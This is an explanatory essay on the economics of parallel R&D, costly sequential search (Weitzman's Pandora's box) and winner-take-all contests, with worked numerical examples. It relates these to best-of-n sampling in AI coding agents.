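# Parallel R&D paths, costly search and winner-take-all contests as precedents for best-of-n AI attempts

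## What changes when only the best attempt counts

Best-of-n is the practice of making n attempts at one task and keeping only the best. Inventors, drug companies and weapons buyers worked this way long before language models existed, and economists have studied the practice since the 1950s. They have looked at funders who back several research projects at once, searchers who pay to inspect one option after another, and contestants who compete for a single prize. Economists disagree about long shots, meaning attempts with a low chance of a high payoff. Work on funders and searchers often finds that long shots are worth paying for, while work on contests finds that competitors take them at a loss.

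Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers best-of-n as a setting. Users can request up to four "best-of-N runs" for a programming task in Codex cloud, according to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*; the default in OpenAI's *Command line options* is one. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a research group at Stanford University, built a coding system that samples ten candidate edits for each reported software issue. Tests written by the model narrow the ten to three, and a further selection step picks one for the codebase, so nine of the ten edits use computing time but are discarded.

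Drug development is an older kind of example, in which companies pay to test several candidates to find one. At the start of July 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech had four COVID-19 vaccine candidates in early trials, and BioNTech (2020) explained that the data would let the companies select one lead candidate for a large study. By the end of the month, BioNTech announced that they had chosen BNT162b2, at a dose of 30 micrograms, for the pivotal trial.

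In both cases, something has to score the attempts, such as a clinical trial, a set of software tests or a person reading code. We call it the judge and assume for now that it makes no mistakes.

When only the best attempt counts, a method that improves the average can be the wrong method. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) argues that an organisation looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea than 100 good ones. A manufacturer, whose results depend on average quality, would rather have 100 good units than one exceptional unit and 99 that go to scrap.

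### Who makes the attempts

"Best of ten" leaves open who makes the ten attempts and who bears their cost.

A funder is a single owner who pays for all the attempts and receives the value of the best one. Pfizer and BioNTech together were in this position, and so is the Codex user. The United States government was also a funder during the Second World War. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts that defence authorities began with five approaches to producing fissionable material for an atomic bomb, each expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million, and carried four of them into production. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models when such duplication makes sense for a single buyer.

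Like the funder, a searcher owns all the attempts, but makes them one at a time and can stop at any point, so the number of attempts depends on the search instead of being fixed beforehand. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply this to language models by treating each response as a closed box that costs something to open and holds an unknown reward, as in the economist Martin Weitzman's Pandora's Box problem. The searcher opens boxes until the best reward so far is good enough. Some coding agents now work in a similar way. *EET* (2026) describes a method that scores each patch (a proposed change to the code) as it arrives and stops generating more if the score is high. It also stops if the score is very low, on the assumption that more attempts are unlikely to fix the bug.

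With rivals, however, nobody owns the whole set of attempts. Each rival makes and pays for their own, and each wants to be first. In a winner-take-all contest, the top-ranked entry receives the whole prize, and the organiser uses that entry. Research often works this way without a formal contest. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many of the possible ways to attack a scientific problem are public knowledge, so competing laboratories choose from much the same list. Some duplication is useful because it raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which competing firms can duplicate one another's work too much.

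A project can be both parallel R&D and a winner-take-all contest. Scherer mentions the pairs of full-scale prototypes that preceded the F-22 and F-35 fighters. The government paid for both prototypes in each pair as parallel attempts, of which it needed one, while the companies that built them were competing for a production contract.

### A safe attempt or a gamble

Suppose a task allows a safe approach and a gamble. A safe attempt always scores 1. A gamble scores 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, so its average score is 0.4. Anyone with a single attempt who wants the highest average score should choose the safe approach.

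Now the owner makes ten independent attempts, and only the best counts. Ten safe attempts give a best score of 1, the same as one safe attempt. Ten gambles all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.107. Otherwise at least one scores 2, so the expected best score is 2 × (1 − 0.107) ≈ 1.79. A gamble's average score is as low as before, but the owner's result now depends on the best score.

Nine gambles and one safe attempt do better still. The best score is 2 unless all nine gambles fail, which happens with probability 0.8^9, or about 0.134. In that case the safe attempt still scores 1, so the expected best score is 2 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.134 = 1.87. The tenth attempt matters only when the other nine have failed, and then the owner faces the same choice as someone with a single attempt, between a certain 1 and an average of 0.4. Replacing another gamble with a second safe attempt lowers the expected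 best score to 1.83, because one safe attempt is enough to guarantee the 1.

The expected best score for smaller numbers of attempts shows where the advice changes:

| Attempts | All safe | All gambles | One safe, the rest gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.87 |

Gambling on every attempt becomes better than playing safe on every attempt once there are four attempts, the most that Codex cloud allows. Combining a gamble with a safe attempt is worthwhile with as few as two attempts.

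The table leaves out costs. If every attempt costs the same, costs don't change the ranking within a row, but they do determine how many attempts are worth making. They also make it useful to search sequentially. A searcher can make the gambles one at a time, stop at the first result of 2, and use the safe attempt only after nine failures. The expected best is still 1.87, but the search takes about 4.5 attempts on average instead of ten. However, it usually takes longer than making all ten attempts at once.

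### When long shots gain nothing

It would be easy to conclude that best-of-n always favours long shots. It doesn't. Suppose an attempt can only succeed or fail, as when a program either passes its tests or does not, and nobody cares how elegantly it passes. Suppose also that each attempt succeeds with a known probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

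1 − (1 − p)^n.

For any n, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises with p. An approach that works 30 per cent of the time beats one that works 20 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and over ten attempts it still leads, by 97 per cent to 89. The gap widens at first as n grows and then narrows, but the better approach always stays ahead. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the chance that every attempt fails is the product of the separate chances of failure, and swapping a better approach for a worse one makes that product larger. The best approach for one attempt is therefore also the best for all n attempts.

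This result does not apply to the gamble in the earlier example because there are two bars to clear. The safe approach always clears the lower bar, a score of 1, and never the higher one. At least one of ten gambles clears both bars 89 per cent of the time, so ten gambles are 11 percentage points less likely than the safe approach to clear the lower bar but 89 points more likely to clear the higher. A single gamble is 80 points less likely to clear the lower bar and only 20 points more likely to clear the higher.

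A long shot can be worth trying when successful results vary in value. In research and development they usually do, often widely, whereas a bug fix is much closer to pass or fail. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations accounted for 48 to 93 per cent of total profits in the samples that he and a colleague studied.

When attempts either pass or fail, a less promising approach can also be worth trying if nobody knows which approach works. Suppose approach A has a 60 per cent chance of being right for the problem and approach B, independently, has a 30 per cent chance. All attempts with an approach succeed if it is right and fail if it is wrong. With only one attempt, A is the better choice. A second attempt at A would have the same result as the first, so the chance of at least one success would stay at 60 per cent. Using the second attempt on B raises that chance to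 72 per cent.

The atomic bomb project was rather like this. Scherer notes that the five approaches changed rank in apparent promise several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 centrifugal separation looked like one of the two best, but by November 1942 it had proved intractable and the authorities had cancelled its production plant. A government that had funded only the centrifuge would have ended up without a working method.

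### Spread and correlation

The gamble's scores are more dispersed than the safe attempt's and lower on average. Raising the gamble's odds to even isolates the effect of dispersion. It then scores 2 half the time and 0 half the time, so its average is 1, the same as the safe attempt's. Economists use the term "mean-preserving spread" for a change that makes outcomes more dispersed without changing their average. With a single attempt, the spread does not affect the expected score. With two independent attempts, it raises the expected best score from 1 to 1.5, and with ten, to almost 2.

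The reason is that bad results have a floor under them. If the best score so far is 1, another attempt that scores 0 does no harm, while one that scores 2 adds a full point. Spreading out an attempt's results makes the good ones better and the bad ones worse, and the owner feels only the first of these effects. Girotra and colleagues prove a version of this for a broad family of distributions: of two processes with the same average and the same number of ideas, the one with more variance has the better expected best idea. (Their proof carries a technical condition, which holds whenever the distribution has a finite average.)

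This also explains why long shots did so badly in the pass-or-fail case. If the only possible results are 0 and 1, the average determines the whole distribution, so two options with the same average can't differ in spread. The original gamble was not a mean-preserving spread, because its results were more dispersed but its average was less than half as high. It was a very bad choice for one attempt but a good one for ten.

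All of this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Attempts are correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together, and correlation removes much of the benefit of best-of-n. In the extreme case, ten of the original gambles all depend on the same draw, so if one fails they all fail, and the expected best is 0.4, the same as for a single gamble. Scherer warns of a milder version in organisations that launch many parallel trials but favor certain broad technical approaches, so that the trials explore similar ideas.

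*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports a coding agent that solved 43.9 per cent of a set of repair tasks in one run. When the researchers ran it five times on every task, at least one run succeeded on 61.0 per cent. If every run had a 43.9 per cent chance on every task, the formula above would predict about 94 per cent. Although each run was a fresh start, the results were not independent, most likely because some tasks are too hard for that agent and it fails on them repeatedly.

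Different agents fail on somewhat different tasks, so pooling their work can solve some tasks that a single agent misses. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single system fixed 396 of a standard set of 500 software issues, while a pool of patches from several systems included at least one correct patch for 443. A developer still has to choose one patch for each issue, so fixing all 443 would require choosing a correct patch every time.

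In every calculation so far, the owner who collected the best score also paid for the failures. In a contest, the organiser collects the best score, but the contestants pay for their own failures. Suppose ten contestants compete for one prize and nine play safe. The tenth can double his chance of winning, from one in ten to one in five, by switching to the gamble, even though this cuts his average score from 1 to 0.4. An organiser who keeps only the winning entry may be pleased if all ten gamble, because the expected best score rises to 1.79. A funder, a searcher and an organiser all calculate the expected best score in the same way, but they differ in whose payoff depends on it and who pays for the other attempts.

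## The case for funding several approaches at once

In the 1950s and 1960s, American economists studied how many attempts a funder should pay for when developing weapons. Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer argued in *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962) that a buyer can usually finish a project sooner by spending more on it. As Scherer (2011) recalls, they said the buyer could put more talent on the work, start later steps before the earlier tests are complete, or run several approaches at once so that at least one "will hit the mark at the earliest possible moment". The buyer should pay more for speed when the finished weapon is more valuable.

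General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed. At an informal meeting in the early 1960s, he insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest, which would mean that funders never have to choose between saving time and saving money.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which studied development policy for the Air Force, gave an example in which Schriever was partly right. It appeared in a 1961 journal article on the same subject as Nelson's 1959 RAND memorandum.

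The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs to choose from. A prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test shows whether the design is Type I, which has probability 0.4 and needs another $50 million and 20 months, or Type II, which has probability 0.6 and needs another $100 million and 50 months. Both types end in a working aircraft, so the designs differ only in cost and development time.

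With one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

and the expected time in months is

20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 58.

With two prototypes built side by side, the Air Force develops a Type I unless both turn out to be Type II, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = $88 million, and the expected time is 50.8 months. The second prototype costs $10 million but cuts the expected development cost by $12 million, so on average the Air Force saves $2 million and gets its fighter seven months earlier.

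With n prototypes, the probability that all of them are Type II is 0.6^n, so the expected cost is 10n + 50 + 50 × 0.6^n and the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6^n.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost if each month counts as $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
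| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

A third prototype cuts development costs by only $7.2 million, less than its own price, so the Air Force should build it only if it values the time saved. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs $1 million, which makes three prototypes the cheapest plan. The third is worth building if a month's delay costs more than about $650,000, and the fourth if it costs more than about $2.2 million.

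### Why the test has to come early

The second prototype pays for itself because the Air Force duplicates only the cheap part of the project. Suppose instead that nobody can tell the two types apart until the Air Force has spent $50 million on development, 40 months after the start. One path still costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. A second path still saves an expected $12 million but now costs $60 million, so the expected total rises to $138 million. The second path would be worthwhile only if each month of delay cost at least about $6.7 million.

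Nelson therefore recommended parallel work mainly in the early, cheaper stages of a programme. He thought the case was clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, when it was very unsure which approach was best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He thought it might even be good strategy to develop several systems completely and award the production contract to the best.

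Burton Klein, also at RAND, used about fifty case studies of military projects to examine whether early tests are really so informative. In *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, Klein (1962) found that paper designs were poor guides, since only three of 24 weapon systems begun after the Second World War ended up with the engine first chosen for them. Serious problems with a jet engine could still emerge after $150 million of spending, but testing a preliminary model, for perhaps $5 million to $15 million, allowed much better predictions than a design study. Klein and his colleagues also compared official forecasts with what happened later, and found that errors in forecast dates and costs shrank at a fairly steady rate as development went on. Because the early stages cost less than the later ones, this steady improvement implies that early spending yields the most information per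 dollar.

Scherer disagreed with some of this in a comment published with Klein's paper. He argued that early tests settle whether a new technology works, but its reliability, operating cost and military usefulness usually stay uncertain until late in the project. He also pointed to drawbacks that Nelson's example leaves out. Parallel projects spread scarce first-rate engineers thinly. They can also overload the managers who have to compare the results, and Scherer had seen this delay projects.

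Some later evidence favours Scherer. *Some issues concerning the effectiveness of parallel strategies in R&D projects* (Abernathy, 1971) estimated that a fairly slow rate of learning best explained the choices and outcomes in 21 projects.

The fighter example is sensitive to the accuracy of the prototype test. If the test identifies a design's type correctly only 80 per cent of the time, building two prototypes gives the Air Force a 54 per cent chance of developing a Type I, compared with 64 per cent under a perfect test. The second prototype then costs $10 million and saves only $7.2 million in development money. If each month saved is worth $1 million, the time it saves is still just enough to justify building it.

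A test can be useful without identifying a winner. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) treats choosing between two approaches as a decision that a project manager faces repeatedly and can postpone, keeping both going until the choice is clear. Continuing the second approach can give the manager better information for that choice, and it also hedges against the first turning out badly.

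### Waiting instead of duplicating

Nelson compared parallel prototypes with a single prototype. Scherer objected that he had left out a third possibility, building prototypes one after another. Under this approach, the Air Force builds one prototype and develops it if it is Type I. If it is Type II, the Air Force drops it and tries another design. After a third prototype, it goes ahead with whatever it has.

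The Air Force always builds the first prototype, and it builds the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.36, so it spends an average of 10 × 1.96 = $19.6 million on prototypes. All three are Type II with probability 0.216. Expected development cost is therefore 0.784 × 50 + 0.216 × 100 = $60.8 million, and the total is $80.4 million. This is less than the cost of any plan in the table, but the fighter takes 65.7 months, almost 15 months longer than with two prototypes in parallel.

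Time and money do trade off. Schriever's claim looked right only because a single prototype with no second chance costs more than either building prototypes in series or building two in parallel. Building in series is better if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000, and building two in parallel is better if it costs more.

The Air Force can also combine the two methods. Say it builds two prototypes together and, if both are Type II, drops them and builds two more. Expected cost falls to $83.7 million, and expected time is 51.1 months. Compared with stopping after the first pair, this saves $4.3 million and adds about nine days. With each month counted as $1 million, the total is $134.8 million, which beats every purely parallel plan. The second pair is a cheap form of insurance, since the Air Force pays for it only 36 per cent of the time. (It does need four designs with the same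 odds.)

### How many attempts to fund

Every design in Nelson's example eventually works, but many projects can fail outright. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, Scherer (1966) derived a simple rule for how many attempts to fund in such projects.

Let each attempt cost c and succeed with probability p, independently of the others. One success is worth V, and further successes add nothing. If the funder already plans n attempts, another one makes a difference only when all n fail and the new one succeeds. The chance of this is p(1 − p)^n. The funder should therefore add attempt n + 1 as long as

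V × p × (1 − p)^n > c.

The left side shrinks with every attempt, so the rule gives a definite stopping point. Here are the results for a success worth 100 and attempts that cost 2 each:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts worth funding | Chance of at least one success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6 | 95% | 83.3 |
| 0.20 | 11 | 91% | 69.4 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 81% | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 60% | 24.3 |
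| 0.03 | 14 | 35% | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | none (the first only breaks even) | – | 0 |

The less likely each attempt is to succeed, the more attempts are worth funding, until the chance is so low that not even one is worthwhile. If each attempt has a 40 per cent chance, six almost guarantee a success, and a seventh would probably be redundant. At 5 per cent, the first six will probably all fail, so a seventh is still worth funding. At 2 per cent, even a single attempt is worth no more than it costs.

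Eighteen attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, earn less than a third as much as six at 40 per cent, so the second column should not be read as a ranking. A funder who can choose either kind should start with the better one. When attempts cost the same but differ in their chances, Scherer advises choosing the most likely to succeed first.

A larger prize increases the number of attempts worth funding much more when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If a success is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the number rises from 6 to 11 when each attempt has a 40 per cent chance, but from none to 114 when the chance is 2 per cent. Scherer searched numerically for the best plan under more realistic assumptions and also found that the best number of attempts depended more strongly on the benefits when the chance of success was lower.

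The rule applies to a funder who must commit to all the attempts before seeing any results. It fits a batch of AI attempts at a programming task better than it fits Nelson's fighter, because the agent has already finished each patch when the tests run, and no expensive second stage remains. A searcher who sees each result before choosing the next option can instead compare options by their reservation prices. An option's reservation price is the guaranteed payoff at which inspecting that option is just worth the cost.

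### One round or several

Success rates in drug discovery are so low that the choice between waiting for results and running duplicate trials matters, so Scherer studied trials that cost $1,000 each, succeed 1 per cent of the time and take a year per round. Success brings a yearly benefit until year 25, and he discounted future money at 6 per cent a year.

When the benefit is $25,000 a year, success at the end of the first year is worth about $296,000 at the start. With this value, the funding rule gives 108 trials for a funder who runs them all at once, which matches Scherer's result. He then let the funder spread the trials equally over up to four rounds and stop after the first round with a success. The table gives his results, with expected profits calculated from his formula.

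| Rounds | Most trials the funder may run | Chance of success | Expected time (years) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 | $88,000 |
| 2 | 174 | 83% | 1.42 | $118,000 |
| 3 | 222 | 89% | 1.70 | $131,000 |
| 4 | 264 | 93% | 1.92 | $139,000 |

The second round adds about $30,000 to expected profit, the third about $14,000 and the fourth about $7,000. The gain from the second round comes from raising the chance of success from 66 to 83 per cent, since the funder can run more trials if the first round fails and avoid paying for them if it succeeds. On average, the two-round funder spends slightly more than the one-round funder.

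Scherer assumed that researchers learn nothing from a failed round. Learning would improve the odds of later attempts and make waiting more attractive, while help between teams working at the same time would favor parallel work.

The exact timetable matters much less. In his 1966 paper, Scherer worked out the cheapest way to spread 60 attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance, over six periods. The best schedule builds up from 6 attempts in the first period to 17 in the last, but it costs only 3.3 per cent less than running 10 in every period.

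All these figures are based on the assumption that one success is enough. If successes vary in quality, a funder who stops at the first one may miss a better one. If the funder instead runs fifty attempts at once, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, there is a 10 per cent chance that five or more will succeed, and the funder can choose among them.

### When a few successes are worth far more than the rest

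To study projects whose payoffs differ widely, Scherer compared research to throwing darts. His board has 100 cells, each with a payoff of $1,000 × 10^z, where z comes from a standard normal distribution. A typical cell pays about $1,000, but roughly one in 44 pays more than $100,000. Each project is a dart that lands on a random cell. If two darts hit the same cell, the second earns nothing.

Scherer simulated 40 boards and between 5 and 100 throws. The largest payoff on a board ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124.

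When darts cost $4,000 or less each, it was best to throw at least 100. At $6,000, the best number was 50, with an average profit of $149,829. A thrower with perfect aim would hit only the cells that paid more than a dart cost, about 22 of them at $6,000. Not knowing the prizes' locations therefore more than doubled the number of attempts worth paying for. At $8,000, though, the best number was 20, about the same as with perfect aim.

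I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, and neither does Scherer. The payoffs are so uneven that 40 boards are too few to average out luck, and he notes that the 20-dart throws were unusually lucky. When darts cost nearly as much as they return, he concludes only that the best number of darts is somewhere between 15 and 40.

The simulation also depends on each dart landing independently. Correlated projects would hit the same cells more often, and total payoffs would fall. Scherer's 1966 example was the Air Force's early work on protecting missiles during re-entry, which favoured heat sinks.

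Scherer's model also differs from best-of-n because it adds up the payoffs from every cell hit, which suits a company that can sell all its successful products. An owner who keeps only the best result gains less from each new dart, and should throw fewer than Scherer's figures indicate.

### The atomic bomb and other success stories

Scherer calls the atomic bomb perhaps the most famous case of parallel funding. The government backed five routes to fissile material at once mainly to save time, since even a month's delay mattered greatly during the war. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) quotes a May 1942 report from James Conant to Vannevar Bush, who directed America's wartime scientific research. Conant thought the five methods were about equally promising but expected their times to production to differ by perhaps six months or a year. He warned that dropping some would risk "betting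 on the slower horse unconsciously". His reasoning is close to the fighter example, in which every design eventually works and the funder pays to avoid the slow ones.

Nelson thought events had proved the policy right. Electromagnetic separation, which had looked relatively unpromising at first, was the earliest method to produce useful quantities of uranium-235 and supplied the first bombs. Gaseous diffusion, the early favourite, produced little until after the war but later proved the best method.

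Scherer instead says that gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb. If he is right, the programme was not strictly best-of-n, because the government combined the output of two routes. It also carried two bomb designs to completion, one using uranium and the other plutonium, and used both. The separation methods changed rank repeatedly, which also makes it harder to tell the story as an outsider's victory.

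The development of Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine is closer to Nelson's model, because the companies chose among their four candidates before the large, expensive trial. But the other three did not go through that trial, and one of them might have done just as well, so the result cannot show how much the companies gained by starting with four.

The same difficulty affects success stories in general, and a programme can also succeed even when funding it was a mistake. In the funding table, an attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success costs 2, and a success is worth 100. A funder who runs 30 of these attempts spends 60, has about a 45 per cent chance of success, and loses 14.5 on average. Yet nearly half of such programmes succeed and make a profit of 40, and each of these could be cited as evidence for backing many long shots.

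Scherer gives several examples of parallel approaches. Thomas Edison is said to have tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament. While developing nylon, DuPont made 81 compounds from one chemical family and pursued five of them. Scherer believes the best-known cases are not unusual, but acknowledges that there is no systematic evidence of how widely funders use parallel approaches.

Selection also affects the research on companies. Klein and his colleagues began their study of how private firms manage development with highly successful firms, because those were more willing to provide information. A fair test would need to include programmes that failed, along with the costs and odds of success that their managers expected before they knew the result. Abernathy and Rosenbloom showed that researchers can collect economic data of this kind from real projects, and their findings suggest that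 managers who ignore it get worse results.

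## The case for trying approaches one at a time, long shots first

All the designs in Nelson's fighter example had the same odds, so an Air Force that built prototypes one at a time only had to decide when to stop. But approaches usually differ in cost, speed and odds, so the searcher also has to decide which to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved both problems together.

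His searcher, Pandora, has several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size. For each box, she knows the odds of each prize, the cost of opening it and how long opening it takes. She learns nothing about the other boxes from opening one. She opens them one at a time, stops whenever she likes and keeps only the best prize she has found.

### Alpha and omega

Weitzman's example is a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, alpha and omega, but will use at most one of them.

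| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Development time | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Saving | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 |
| Average saving | 77.5 | 48 |
| Value if developed alone | 55.45 | 19.67 |

The interest rate is 10 per cent per period, so the department divides a saving by 1.1 for each period it waits. Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky, and it saves more on average. Weitzman guessed that most economists and engineers would develop it first.

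Suppose the department does so. If alpha saves 100, it should stop, because going on to develop omega would be worth only 85.8. If alpha saves 55, going on is worth 56.0, slightly more than stopping. The whole plan is worth

−15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0) / 1.1 = 55.9.

If the department starts with omega instead, it stops if omega saves 240 and otherwise develops alpha. This plan is worth

−20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.45) / 1.21 = 56.3.

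The department should therefore develop omega first, even though alpha is better on every measure in the table except the largest possible saving.

The reason is easier to see if we ignore interest. A department that starts with alpha should go on to omega however much alpha saves, so it always spends 35. A department that starts with omega has a one in five chance of finding the 240, in which case it doesn't pay for alpha. Both end up with the same technology, but starting with omega reduces average spending by 0.2 × 15 = 3, so that plan is worth 78, compared with 75 for starting with alpha.

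### A reservation price for every box

Suppose Pandora already has a sure payoff of z and can open one more box before she stops. If the prize X is larger than z, she gains X − z, and if it is smaller, she keeps z. She should open the box if her average gain is more than the opening cost c. The box's reservation price is the z at which the two are equal:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c,

where E stands for the average over all possible prizes. Without interest, omega's reservation price solves 0.2 × (240 − z) = 20, which gives 140. Alpha's solves 0.5 × (100 − z) = 15, which gives 70.

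With interest, opening a box also delays the payoff that Pandora already has. Her reservation price for omega then solves z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8z) / 1.21, which gives about 58.0. For alpha, the equation is z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5z) / 1.1, which gives about 55.8, so omega still narrowly comes first.

Weitzman proved that an optimal strategy for Pandora is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop when her best prize so far exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

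These rules save a great deal of calculation because Pandora can work out each box's reservation price from that box alone. Without the rules, she would have to work backwards through every set of boxes that might still be closed, and twenty boxes have more than a million such sets.

The formula is especially simple for a box that contains a prize R with probability p and otherwise nothing. The equation becomes p × (R − z) = c, so

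z = R − c/p.

Adam (1999) gives an example in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* with two boxes that each cost 20 to open. The red box pays 70 with probability 0.9, and the green box pays 200 with probability 0.15. After the opening cost, red alone yields 43 on average and green alone yields 10. But green has the higher reservation price, 66.7 against 47.8, and starting with green yields 46.55 on average, compared with 44 for starting with red.

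Long shots do not always come first, however. If every box offers the same prize, the formula puts the box with the lowest c/p first, and if the costs are also equal, that is the box most likely to succeed. This agrees with Scherer's advice about attempts that simply succeed or fail. With equal costs, a long shot needs a larger prize to be opened before a likelier one.

Trying the long shot first also requires a low enough cost per attempt. If each attempt costs c in the earlier choice between a safe attempt that scores 1 and a gamble that scores 2 with probability 0.2, the gamble's reservation price is 2 − 5c and the safe attempt's is 1 − c. The searcher should therefore gamble first only if an attempt costs less than 0.25.

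### Why the rules work

Weitzman's proof is long and technical. Kleinberg, Waggoner and Weyl (2016) give a shorter proof for the case without delays in *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search*, and they explain it with an idea from finance.

Suppose an investor offers to pay the cost of opening a box. In return, if Pandora takes the prize, the investor receives any part of it above the box's reservation price. For omega, the investor pays 20 and has a 20 per cent chance of receiving 240 − 140 = 100, so the deal breaks even on average. Every box's reservation price is defined so that the investor breaks even in this way, as long as Pandora always takes a prize that exceeds it. If she sometimes leaves such a prize behind, the investor loses money on average.

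Pandora can now open boxes for free, but the prize she keeps is capped at its box's reservation price. Her original payoff equals her share plus the investor's profit or loss. The investor can at best break even on average, and Pandora's share cannot exceed the largest capped prize among all the boxes. So no strategy can have an average payoff higher than the average of the largest capped prize.

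Pandora reaches this limit by following her rules. She opens boxes in descending order of reservation price, so a prize above its own reservation price is also above the reservation price of every unopened box. She stops and takes it, and the investor breaks even. If no prize exceeds its own reservation price, she stops only when her best prize is larger than anything she could keep from an unopened box. Either way, she ends up with the largest capped prize.

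Beyhaghi and Cai (2023), in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*, check the argument on alpha and omega with an interest rate of zero. Omega's capped prize is 140 or 0, and alpha's is 70 or 55. The larger of the two averages 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 78, which equals the value of starting with omega. The argument also explains why Pandora loses an average of 3 by starting with alpha. One time in ten, alpha pays 100 and omega pays 240, so Pandora takes omega and alpha's investor misses out on 30.

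### Bad results and wide spreads

A box's reservation price depends only on the prizes above that price. If omega paid 100 instead of 0 when it failed, it would be far more valuable, but without interest its reservation price would still be 140. Weitzman explains that Pandora can open a box at any time, so the only reason to open it now is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search. She can always come back to a poorer prize later.

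A mean-preserving spread can therefore raise a box's reservation price but never lower it. Suppose alpha paid 120 or 35 instead of 100 or 55. Its average would still be 77.5, but its reservation price without interest would rise from 70 to 90. Pandora is more likely to stop after the good result because it is now 20 higher. Lowering the bad result by 20 doesn't reduce the reservation price, because that result was already below it.

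If two boxes have the same average and the same cost, the searcher should open the riskier one first. This resembles the earlier finding that more variable attempts have a better expected best score, but it also determines the order in which to try them.

### First does not mean most valuable

The department does best by trying omega first, but alpha is worth much more. Without omega, the value of the department's best plan falls from 56.3 to 55.5, and without alpha it falls to 19.7. Even when the department starts with omega, it ends up using alpha 80 per cent of the time. Starting with alpha instead would lower the plan's value by only 0.4.

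A department that could fund only one project should choose alpha. More generally, Weitzman's rules do not cover how to choose a subset of boxes when Pandora can open only some of them. Once she has chosen the subset, she can apply the rules to it. The advice to try long shots first is for a searcher who can continue after a failure and stop after a success.

Being able to stop can be worth far more than choosing the right order. Kleinberg and colleagues consider a prize of M that each attempt finds with probability 1/M. If M is 1,000 and there is no limit on attempts, a searcher who stops at the first success makes 1,000 attempts on average. A funder who must choose the number of attempts beforehand can use the funding rule from the previous section.

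| Cost of an attempt | Profit, one at a time | Profit, best fixed batch | Attempts in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 670 | 2,302 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 154 | 693 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 5 | 106 |

The funder still gets about three quarters of the searcher's profit when attempts are cheap, but almost nothing when an attempt costs nearly as much as it returns on average. In that case, a large batch would waste too many attempts beyond the first success, and a small one would probably fail.

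### When Weitzman's assumptions fail

Weitzman listed many things his model leaves out, including correlated prizes, learning, parallel search and abandoning a project halfway. He warned that his rules do not generalise easily, though he thought something like them should be part of any good sequential search. Later work has tested how far this holds.

Correlation between prizes is the most serious problem, because opening one box then changes the odds for the others. Weitzman thought it would often be better to start with a box whose prize is closely related to the rest, since it is more informative, but he saw no simple way to turn this into a rule. Beyhaghi and Cai have since reported that when prizes can be correlated arbitrarily, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what the best predetermined order would earn.

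The rules can still be optimal with a simpler kind of learning. In Adam's model, boxes come in several colours, and a searcher who opens one learns about others of the same colour but nothing about those of different colours. The searcher recalculates the reservation prices after every result and otherwise follows Weitzman's rules. This is optimal if, roughly, the prices only fall as results come in.

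Suppose a searcher can try the same approach repeatedly, and it has an even chance of being right for the problem. If it is right, each attempt finds a prize of 100 with probability 0.4. If it is wrong, every attempt fails. Each attempt costs 10. The approach starts with a reservation price of 50, which falls to 33 after one failure and 6 after two. After three failures it is below zero, and the searcher should give up. If another approach had a reservation price of 40, the searcher should switch to it after the first failure.

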